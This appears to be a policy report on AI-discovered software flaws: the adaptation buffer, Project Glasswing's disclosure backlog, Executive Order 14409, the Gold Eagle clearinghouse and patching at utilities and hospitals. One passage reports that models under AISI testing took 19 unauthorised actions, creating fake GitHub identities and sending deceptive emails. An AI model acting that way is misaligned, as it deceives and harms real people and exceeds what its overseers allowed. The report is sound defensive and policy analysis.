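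This was an easy test because Anthropic knew whom to tell and neither finding affected any system in use, so hospitals and banks had nothing to install. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that in December the White House repeated the government's view that recent cryptographic discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Such reassurance helps small security teams decide what they can safely ignore.

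### How long the adaptation buffer lasts

The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance in a restricted frontier model and its wide availability. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner introduced the idea in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Her argument starts from the falling cost of matching any given level of AI ability. She writes that tasks which once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

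To show where permanent control would lead, Toner asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons needed less uranium every year. Ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, so eventually anyone with a large enough plot of land would be a suspect.

Toner would rather use the delay than try to make it permanent. She suggests a large programme to teach infrastructure operators about the attacks they will soon face and help them change their practices. She adds that makers of defensive software could build in the latest AI capabilities before attackers get them. She says she is no expert in cybersecurity and offers both ideas only as sketches.

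Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep their newest models private for a while, or researchers can get better at predicting what the next models will do. Better prediction helps because she measures the buffer from when people can clearly see a capability coming, which may be before any model has it.

Defenders currently have only a few months before open-weight models match a new frontier model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July, AISI estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, a four-month lag ends in early August and a seven-month lag ends in early November.

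Those dates may be too early for Mythos Preview. It was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in writing exploits, so open-weight models that stay on that trend could take closer to a year to catch up. But Toner also warns that somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

A browser that updates itself can receive a fix within days of its release. A large company may need weeks or months to test a patch and install it on all its machines, and a utility may keep the same pump controller for more than a decade. Four to seven months is enough for the browser and probably for a well-run company. It is far too short to replace the controller, but long enough to disconnect it from the internet or put a barrier in front of it.

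Even the well-run company has less time than these figures suggest, because finding the flaw and writing the patch use up part of the buffer. Attackers who study the published patch may also be ready to attack long before a powerful model becomes widely available.

### Early access through the AI companies

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an attempt to use the buffer. By June 2026, about 200 organisations had joined or were about to join, and would share the $100 million in free use of the model.

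Defenders who get free access to a model still need people to check what it finds. In the cryptography project, one run cost about $100,000 in fees, and The Decoder reports that researchers then spent several hundred hours checking the results. A large technology company can assign staff to that work, but a volunteer who maintains a software package in the evenings probably doesn't have the time.

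Many of Glasswing's members make or maintain software that others depend on. Choosing them makes sense if the aim is to find flaws in shared software, which is close to the best-shot case. Once Apple or a Linux developer fixes a flaw, every user can have the patch, including those who never had access to the model. Glasswing does much less for a hospital whose main weakness is its own badly configured server, because no software company will find that weakness.

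OpenAI also gives vetted partners restricted access to models built for cybersecurity, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes. In *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said it would use a programme called Daybreak to widen access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards. Unlike Mythos Preview, Astra is open to ordinary customers, but the version on general release refuses advanced cyber requests.

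The company can relax the safeguards for one customer at a time, which makes it easier to add defenders gradually. But it also has to judge who is a genuine defender. A hospital known to the company's sales team can prove that it is one more easily than a freelance researcher in another country can.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (*Federal Register*, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to create a secret test of how good AI models are at cyberattacks, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

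The same agencies had to design a voluntary arrangement with AI developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government also jointly choose which partners get the model early, to better protect critical infrastructure. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, an earlier draft that Trump declined to sign allowed the government 90 days, and this was its only substantive difference from the final order.

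The 30-day period applies only to the government's access, and the order sets no minimum period for the trusted partners, who could in principle get the model a day before everyone else. In practice the partner phase may be longer, and Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the delay before general release can then exceed 30 days.

| Who | When they learn | What they receive | What they can do |
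|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reviewers | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | The model | Test it and help to choose the partners |
| Trusted partners | Before general release, with no minimum period | The model, on agreed terms | Search their own software and networks for flaws |
| Makers of flawed software | When someone reports a flaw to them | Details of that flaw | Write a patch |
| Hospitals and utilities without early access | When a software maker releases a patch or an agency issues a warning | The patch, or general advice | Install the patch, or limit the damage until they can |

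The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but section 3 does not require them to tell infrastructure operators anything. Its test covers only cyber abilities, so a DNA supplier would learn nothing from it about a model that was dangerous in biology.

Section 2 of the order creates a clearinghouse for software flaws and requires CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order depends on money that Congress has already approved, so CISA cannot promise a small utility the staff to use those tools.

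### The June suspension

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the public version of Mythos 5 and the measure as a ban on foreigners using it. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the controls forced Anthropic to remove the models from public access, for Americans as well as foreigners.

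A security team that used Fable to check code or sort vulnerability reports had to switch to another model or go back to doing the work by hand. The flaws already found still needed patches. Teams outside the United States were most at risk of losing access again, because the controls targeted foreigners.

The interruption was temporary. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. But defenders had seen that they could lose a tool through no fault of their own. The sensible precaution is to have a second supplier, or a weaker open-weight model that nobody can withdraw once it has been downloaded.

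OpenAI was more cautious two weeks later, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of trusted partners. It said the government had asked it to do this, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". OpenAI said it had told the government who the partners were, while Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the government vetted them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says they all appeared to be US companies.

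On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch. The partners' guaranteed head start was therefore about twelve days, which is enough to find some flaws but rarely enough to get patches to everyone who needs them.

The Center for American Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation say that these events turned a voluntary scheme into de facto licensing. The order rules out compulsory licensing, and Just Security argues that the administration would have needed legal authority from Congress to impose it. Informal pressure is hard for defenders to plan around. An analysis in Lawfare suggests that a developer's relations with the government may matter as much as its model's safety.

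### A framework that few have read

An official told Semafor that the administration had finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). The administration presented the framework to selected companies at the White House on 4 August but did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people briefed on those meetings.

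According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies carry out the 30-day review, during which the models stay in high-security storage with detailed logs of who opens them. These officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, so the government may learn of a new capability months after the developer first noticed it.

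The framework also limits employees' access to a model during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, who often use a new model long before the public can. If that is right, the rule reduces the risk of a leak or an accident, but it could also stop the developer from using the model to find flaws for defenders to fix during those weeks.

The framework excludes open-weight models, but the buffer ends when an open-weight model with the same ability comes out. The government may therefore examine a closed model at the start of the buffer and still have no warning of when everybody will be able to download an equivalent. Nolan notes that the exclusion also covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most. If the US government tested a Chinese model as soon as it appeared, defenders would at least learn how much time they had left, even though the review would not stop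 the company from releasing it.

Some open-weight developers have a different worry about the exclusion, which is that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed the unanswered questions.

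It is unclear who counts as a trusted partner. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that membership may be among the most sought-after in corporate America, but companies don't know how the programme works. Without knowing the criteria, a utility can't prepare an application. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, gives an extreme example of how a president could abuse secret selection by giving one political party early access before an election and refusing it to the other.

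Officials have good reason to keep the test itself secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to stay just under the threshold. That reason does not apply to the criteria for choosing partners. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* makes a similar distinction for the models, proposing that officials could keep the tests classified but publish a rough measure of computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

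Axios could not establish whether any foreign governments qualify as trusted partners, and Conner asks whether the framework forbids developers from sharing models with them at all. Companies in the United States and allied countries run much of the same software, so a foreign agency that finds and reports a flaw would usually help protect Americans too. O'Brien and colleagues had recommended passing information about dangerous capabilities to other affected governments, for instance through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

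### How widely to share a dangerous model

Each additional user might leak the model's findings, lend out a password or turn out to be a criminal. Honest users can do damage too. While testing Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nolan reports that the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. A defender with less expertise than AISI might well choose similar settings to see everything a model can do.

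Keeping the group small also has drawbacks. Members gain an advantage over their competitors, and many flaws go unnoticed because nobody with access is looking for them. Attackers who get a comparable model a few months later will be able to look for those flaws.

How many defenders should get early access to a model depends on which flaws they are looking for. A few hundred skilled teams can search the most important shared software, and the resulting patches protect everyone else. Adding thousands of hospitals to that group would increase the risk of leaks without finding many more flaws in Windows or Linux. But only someone with access to a hospital's network can find an exposed server there, and there are far too many hospitals for a small group to cover. A security company or public agency may serve hospitals better by running the model for them and sending each one a short list of things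 to fix, so that the hospitals don't need the model themselves.

In late August 2026 more than 100 technology, cybersecurity and financial companies signed an open letter asking governments, AI companies and security firms to give infrastructure operators access to advanced AI and to develop defensive tools that use it. They also called for faster repair of the most dangerous flaws, and for more government coordination and funding, but made no financial commitments of their own in the letter. IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) names Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Visa and Mastercard among the signatories.

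Wolfgang Goerlich, one of the security specialists IANS consulted, noted that none of the letter's 116 signatories was a hospital or a water utility. Another, Summer Craze Fowler, asked who at a local water company would build the controls needed to run such a model safely. She proposed subsidised tools and a corps of trained defenders to help operators use them. Josh More thought retiring old systems and restricting what each user can do would achieve more than another new technology.

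These specialists advise companies on security for a living, so they have some interest in recommending expert help. Their objection is still strong, because free access to a model does little for an organisation that has nobody to run it. IANS suggests starting small, with a tool that sorts a utility's known flaws by urgency so that its few technicians can spend their time on repairs.

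## Finding software flaws and distributing the fixes

A security team that runs Mythos Preview on a large program gets a list of suspected flaws. People then have to check which ones are real and not already reported, tell the program's maintainers, write a patch, and get it to everyone who runs the software. AI has sped up the search far more than these later steps. In a May 2026 update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that progress used to depend on how fast people could find flaws and now depends on how fast they can check, report and patch them.

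### One flaw from discovery to patch

wolfSSL is a free, open-source cryptography library that billions of devices use to make secure connections. One of its jobs is to check certificates, the digital documents that show a website really belongs to a particular bank or email provider. Mythos Preview found a flaw in this check and wrote an exploit that forges certificates. An attacker could have used it to run a fake banking website that customers couldn't tell from the real one.

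Somebody has to reproduce a suspected flaw by triggering it in a working copy of the software, then judge how serious it is. Anthropic leaves most of this work to six outside security firms. By 2 November 2026, its models had flagged 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source software and the firms had reviewed 6,376, about one in six, according to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic says this human review limits the speed of the whole process.

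Anthropic and the firms also check whether a fix already exists. They can search public records, but they can't see another researcher's private report. Only a maintainer or clearinghouse that receives both reports can tell that they describe the same flaw. Duplicates become more likely as more people search the same code with similar models.

The finder then reports the flaw privately to the maintainer, ideally with a suggested fix. Findings pile up at this stage as well. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but maintainers had received reports of only 1,862 of them. Somebody else had already reported some of the other 4,147, but Anthropic says many are waiting because it lacks the capacity to send the reports. It had also sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without any outside check, in some cases because they asked for them straight away.

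Next the maintainer writes a patch and tests it, because a careless change to wolfSSL could make devices reject genuine certificates and lose their connections. In May, Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. The true average is probably higher, because that figure leaves out flaws still waiting for a patch. Only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported by then had been patched.

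When the patch is ready, the maintainer releases a new version and usually publishes an advisory. The flaw also gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue, so that everyone can refer to it the same way. The wolfSSL flaw is CVE-2026-5194.

The new version of wolfSSL protects a device such as a router only after the manufacturer builds it into the device's software and the owner installs the update. Owners often don't know that their device contains wolfSSL, so CISA encourages buyers to ask for a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a product.

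### How many flaws have patches

The counts on Anthropic's dashboard show where the backlog is. A mailing-list post at Openwall (2026) copied the dashboard's text and so preserves the May figures for reports and patches.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
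| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 23 weeks, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and released about 23 patches a week. At that pace the existing backlog would take nearly four years to clear, even if Anthropic stopped reporting. Not every report needs a patch, though, because some of the unchecked ones are false alarms and maintainers judge some real bugs too minor to fix. Anthropic also misses some patches, because maintainers can repair a flaw without announcing it.

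In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) found the early figures odd, since almost none of the flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic was asking outsiders to trust numbers they couldn't check. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the full description, for each finding it has reported or plans to report. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. The hash doesn't prove when Anthropic found the flaw, because the dates come from the company's own records. Outsiders also can't check most of the total this way, since by November Anthropic had published only 7,349 hashes for its 37,966 suspected flaws.

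In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared this ledger of hashes with the dashboard. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed only 202. Delay may explain part of the gap, since Anthropic had updated the ledger only in occasional batches. Anthropic had also withdrawn 245 findings, more than the ledger showed as fixed, and had reported 18 flaws that already had patches. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, but anyone could repeat his count from the public ledger.

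He also found that Claude overrates the danger. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic's own May figures also show overrating. Reviewers found that 91% of the flaws Claude had rated high or critical were real, but only 62% deserved the rating. When nearly every report is rated high or critical, the ratings don't help a maintainer with fifty new reports decide which five to open first.

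Flaws get fixed much faster when a company's own staff can fix them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says its corporate customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It says they were fast because they were repairing their own code. Open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers, who must first understand a stranger's report.

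Volunteers were already short of time because they had been receiving many worthless AI-written bug reports, and some of the volunteers asked Anthropic to slow down. Even a good batch of reports takes work to sort. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, received five findings from Mythos Preview. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a minor security flaw, which sceptics of the model often cite.

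Anthropic has since said in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* that it paces its reports to what maintainers can handle. It also funds a partnership with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation that helps maintainers sort reports. Pacing reduces the load on volunteer maintainers but leaves more known flaws unreported, and someone else may find them in the meantime.

### Why a patch also helps attackers

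A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. For example, a patch for a water company's remote-access program might add one line that rejects user names longer than 64 characters. An attacker who compares the old and new versions can find that line, guess what a longer name used to do, and try one on every company that hasn't updated. Developing an exploit this way used to take skill and days of work. According to Cybersecurity Dive, attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into an exploit within minutes.

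Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the software before and after the patch, even if nobody announces the patch. Without an announcement, though, engineers at a water company, for example, have no reason to treat the update as urgent.

Holding the patch back isn't safe either, since attackers may find the flaw themselves. In autumn 2026, intruders combined three flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, which companies use to let staff into their networks from outside, before Ivanti knew about any of them. The security firm Volexity noticed the break-ins and told Ivanti, which wrote patches. On 30 October CISA added two of the flaws to its public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) reports that CISA gave federal civilian agencies until 2 November to deal with one of them and until 13 November for the other. The intruders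 had stolen passwords, so they could still get in after a device was patched. Agencies also had to search for signs of a break-in.

The security company Mandiant reported in March 2026 that patches arrived on average seven days after exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This average covers only flaws that attackers used, and a few long-running secret attacks can shift it a lot, so it doesn't mean that attackers had exploits for most of the 4,458 flaws in Anthropic's backlog. But for the flaws that matter most, even a software maker that patches as soon as it hears of a problem is often too late for some of its customers.

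### What deadlines do

A software maker that receives a private report of a flaw can ignore it. Patching costs money, and customers can't complain about a flaw they have never heard of. Researchers therefore set a date after which they will publish the details even if there is no patch. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of Trail of Bits, a security firm, gives the maker 90 days to produce a patch. If the maker meets the deadline, the firm waits another 30 days before publishing, so that users have time to install the patch. Google's flaw-finding team, Project Zero, has a similar rule.

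In May, Anthropic followed the convention of waiting 90 days before publishing a flaw. It now aims to publish critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and others after 45, or after a patch comes out, unless it sees a strong security reason to wait. There is a decent case for the shorter limits. If several models can find the same flaw, it is less likely to stay secret for three months, and defenders who know about it can at least block access to the affected program. But a volunteer with dozens of reports to handle can't work three times as fast to meet a 30-day deadline.

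It is also unclear how firmly Anthropic enforces its deadlines. In June, VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit without publication, and another 168 were due to reach it within a month. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, but by 2 November it knew of only 629 patches in total. Even allowing for the reports it later withdrew, several hundred flaws had probably gone more than five months without a recorded patch. Publishing all of them would have given attackers a long list of targets, but if software makers come to expect extensions, they will have much less reason to meet the deadline.

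### The public catalogues

Most organisations learn about flaws from CVE records, which their scanning tools read automatically. IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) reports more than 67,000 new records by mid-September 2026 and cites a forecast of 96,000 for the year. In its mid-year update, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, had forecast about 66,000 for the whole of 2026, according to GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026).

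By November, Anthropic's own scans had led to 230 CVE records, well under 1% of the total. That count excludes any flaws Glasswing's partners found in their own products. Many other researchers now use AI too, but their findings are hard to separate from the rest of the catalogue.

The catalogue was fragile before the surge. In 2025 it nearly lost its US government funding but got a last-minute reprieve. Some flaws receive a number almost at once, while others wait weeks or months, depending on which of the many authorised organisations handles them. CISA now wants to shift its focus from adding records to making them complete and reliable, but its framework sets no deadlines. Cian Heasley, a security consultant interviewed by IT Pro, points out that a cleaner list doesn't reduce the number of patches organisations have yet to install.

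A hospital can't act on 67,000 records and doesn't need to. Jay Gazlay, who runs vulnerability management at CISA, told a conference in October that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored", as MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reports. He advised agencies to start with systems that face the internet and flaws attackers already use. He also said his team had used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only crash a program, into one that let an attacker run commands on the machine. Agencies will therefore have to revisit some of the flaws they set aside.

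### Gold Eagle

On 14 July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to reduce these queues. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 had required the Treasury Secretary to form it within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators. According to the order's text in the Federal Register, the clearinghouse is to find and validate flaws, decide which to fix first, coordinate patch distribution, and keep participants from scanning the same software twice.

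Officials said on a press call that Gold Eagle was already taking in reports of software flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Engineers from government and industry would rank the flaws and help fix them, and AI models such as Mythos would help find them. Officials were still building a way to send details to the affected companies without leaking them.

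Reports go through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It lets the person who found a flaw, the affected software makers and the coordinators work on a case together in private. If two banks and an AI company had each reported the wolfSSL flaw to Gold Eagle, its software should have matched the reports, and the maintainers would have received one case instead of three.

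CISA's fact sheet of 14 August gives Gold Eagle a more modest role than the order does, describing it as software that takes in AI-generated reports, validates them and removes duplicates. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, explains that a report that meets CISA's standards then opens a case in VINCE. On this account, Gold Eagle mostly screens reports for an existing office.

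Much of the existing reporting process is unchanged. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) quotes CISA's instruction that researchers should keep using VINCE directly for traditional reports. Companies still run their own disclosure programmes, and attack victims still report through the usual incident channels. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix anything.

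### What sceptics doubt and what they concede

A month after the launch, Alex Stamos, security chief at the software security company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that he saw no need for the clearinghouse because private companies were already doing the job well. IBM and Red Hat have started a coordination project called Lightwell, the Linux Foundation has started Akrites, and the software company Chainguard has started Athena. Stamos would rather see the government rebuild CISA, which has lost many staff and partnerships. Critics also question whether the Treasury should be in charge.

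Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and has long worked on disclosure, doubted that Gold Eagle could prevent duplicate scanning, because researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. She thought it might at least stop federal agencies from duplicating each other's work. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thought validation mattered less than before, because companies that use Mythos and similar models have become better at weeding out false alarms.

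Staffing looks like the more serious problem. Moussouris said that the CERT Coordination Center, the Carnegie Mellon team behind VINCE, had too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could sit there for weeks or months. Later, in October, Gazlay said that Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, whereas Anthropic's six outside firms have reviewed 6,376 findings in total. Unless Gold Eagle's software can safely reject or merge nearly everything it receives, its analysts will face a longer queue than maintainers do now.

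A central store of unpatched flaws also attracts spies and criminals, who could break into one database instead of many software projects. The danger is real, but Gold Eagle did not create it. Anthropic already holds details of tens of thousands of suspected flaws, which would be about as useful to a thief.

Even the critics see some useful work for the clearinghouse. Moussouris said it would be valuable if it validated reports, merged duplicates and sent each fix to everyone affected. Lorenc wanted the government to tell people about flaws and what they can do about them. Unlike volunteer maintainers, government agencies know which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting. They can also tell a utility how to protect an old controller that will never get a patch. Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies that sell software security, so they have some interest in keeping this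 work in the private sector. That makes Lorenc's support for a government role more persuasive.

Gold Eagle is hard to judge by results because the government has published so few. In its launch announcement, the White House (2026) mentioned open-source partners and infrastructure companies without naming them, and gave no number of reports or patches. SC Media said Anthropic was expected to take part. In late October, more than three months after the launch, Gazlay was still describing the volume the platform was preparing for, not the cases it had closed. In August, Moussouris had urged officials to record a baseline for measuring progress. Anthropic's dashboard has discrepancies, but it still gives outsiders more information about Anthropic's results than the government has given about Gold Eagle's.

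### Protecting firms that report

A company that tells the government about a flaw in its product may worry that a regulator will fine it, customers will sue, or competitors will learn its secrets. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks for companies that share signs of an attack or ways to defend against one. It protects them from lawsuits over the sharing, lets competitors cooperate without breaking antitrust law, keeps the information confidential, and limits how regulators can use it.

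An official told reporters in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the cyber information-sharing law. Congress wrote the law to last ten years, until 30 September 2025, and has since extended it for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. The law had lapsed twice by 23 November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

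MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 trade associations, including groups for banks, hospitals and water utilities, back section 1706 of the House's defence bill, which would extend the cyber information-sharing law to 2035. But the Senate hadn't begun debating its own version of the bill by early November. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, insists that any long renewal include a provision on free speech. A company that finds a flaw in November and expects to take 90 days to patch it can't be sure that the law will still protect what it shares in January.

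Even while the law is in force, it is unclear how far it covers Gold Eagle. Two weeks after the launch, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) found no official guidance on whether the clearinghouse would keep submissions confidential. In September, Wiley Rein was still advising companies to check their position and, if necessary, seek protection by contract. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, told GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies may hesitate most to report flaws that have no fix yet. Reports of those flaws would give the clearinghouse the longest head start.

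The EU's Cyber Resilience Act instead imposes duties on companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. Under Article 14, which applies from 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A manufacturer that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the Act, reporting does not in itself increase a company's liability.

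A company in Ivanti's position that sold its product in the EU would therefore have had a day to give an early warning. The wolfSSL flaw and nearly all the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard would not have triggered this duty unless somebody had used them in an attack. Manufacturers may report unexploited flaws voluntarily, as American companies may. Article 14 does not apply to an AI company that finds flaws in other people's software, or to a volunteer who maintains software.

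From 11 December 2027, the Act will give those volunteers more help. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component of its product will have to tell the maintainer and, if it has written a fix, share the code. For example, a router company that repairs wolfSSL for its own customers would have to share the repair with the maintainers, which would save them from writing the patch themselves.

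## Installing fixes and limiting damage at infrastructure operators and public bodies

Attackers often get in through flaws that already have patches. Even foreign states frequently broke into British organisations this way, according to *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026) by techUK, a trade association. techUK was summarising the annual review by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber defence.

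Faster patching would stop only some attacks, because a patch doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen password. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reports that, in the same review, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: attackers exploited an internet-facing program, sent a phishing message, misused a genuine account, or came in through a remote-access service.

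### From a published patch to a protected machine

When the maker of the water company's remote-access program publishes its patch, the company's engineers first need an inventory of the machines and programs they run, including who looks after each. Without one, they may not know that an old laptop at a pumping station still runs the faulty version.

In October 2026 the NCSC told British organisations to prepare for emergency fixes to PHP, server software used by many websites. LBC's *Websites across whole internet may go dark* reports a warning from the security company Wordfence that automatic updates to WordPress, a popular website builder, would not install the PHP fix. Website owners had to find out who maintained the server their site ran on. A council whose website was built by a contractor years ago could easily lose the first day finding this out.

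The engineers then decide what to patch first. The NCSC suggests a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorisation, a short series of questions, such as whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can reach the machine, and what would stop working if they got in. The remote-access program ranks near the top because it faces the internet and gives access to the pumps. A more severe flaw in an office computer with no outside connection can wait.

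Next they test the patch, ideally on a spare controller. A small utility may have no spare, so it has to ask the supplier whether the patch works with its equipment or try it on the live system. Before installing the patch, the engineers save the current settings and fill the storage tanks so that the pumps can stop for an hour. They also keep the old version ready in case the pumps don't restart.

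After installing a fix, infrastructure operators and public bodies check that every machine runs the new version. They also look for signs of an earlier break-in, as federal agencies had to with the Ivanti flaws.

Many organisations are slow even to discover flaws in their systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* quotes Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust, who says many firms scan once a month and some once a quarter. A firm that scans monthly can lose four weeks before anyone begins to test a patch.

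### Limiting damage when patching has to wait

Some American water treatment plants date from the 1940s and 1950s. Melvin Newman, a software executive interviewed for Contractor Magazine's *Wave of Cyberattacks Targets Nation's Water Infrastructure*, says their owners kept the old control systems because they were extremely reliable. Those systems weren't designed to be online, but operators later added internet-connected devices to monitor and control them more easily, and sometimes accidentally removed the only barrier between the pumps and the outside world.

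The maker of a water utility's old controller may no longer produce patches for it. If a patch exists, a mistake in it could stop the water supply, so the operator has good reason to hesitate to install it. Hospitals have a similar problem with equipment they use day and night. The manufacturer often controls the software on a scanner, and the hospital may need its permission to change anything.

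An operator that can't patch quickly can still limit the damage from a break-in by separating its networks. For example, a firewall in front of the pump controllers can let through commands from only two named computers, so an intruder who gets into the billing office's email can't go straight on to the pumps. The separation fails if someone opens a connection for a supplier's repair visit and forgets to close it.

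Staff can also run much of the equipment by hand if they know how and there are enough of them. One technician can open a valve and read a gauge, but can't be at five pumping stations at once. A hospital that switches to paper records needs blank forms and nurses who have used them before.

Backups let an operator restore a controller's program and settings after an attack. At least one copy has to be offline, because an intruder can delete or encrypt anything reachable over the network. Engineers should practise restoring from the offline copy. They may find that it is missing a password they need, or that the plant can't restart its machines in the order they had assumed.

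A recent attack on a British ministry shows the value of a fallback. In late November 2026 a cyberattack disrupted some online services of the Department for Work and Pensions, but benefit and pension payments continued as normal. The department promised not to penalise claimants who missed appointments because of the attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, though the government has not said which ones or how.

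### The "patch wave" and the warnings that followed

In May 2026 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told all organisations to prepare for a rush of software updates. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) attributes the rush to "technical debt", the backlog of problems that builds up when organisations put short-term gains ahead of building resilient products. Whitehouse expected AI to expose this backlog quickly in both free and commercial software.

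He advised organisations to start with the systems that face the internet and work inwards, and to turn on automatic updates. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* sets out several exceptions. Organisations should update automatically only where this doesn't interrupt a service. Elsewhere, they should rank updates by risk and accept some disruption. They should install an update sooner if attackers are already using the flaw it fixes, especially in a system that faces the internet. If equipment no longer receives patches, they should arrange new support for it or replace it.

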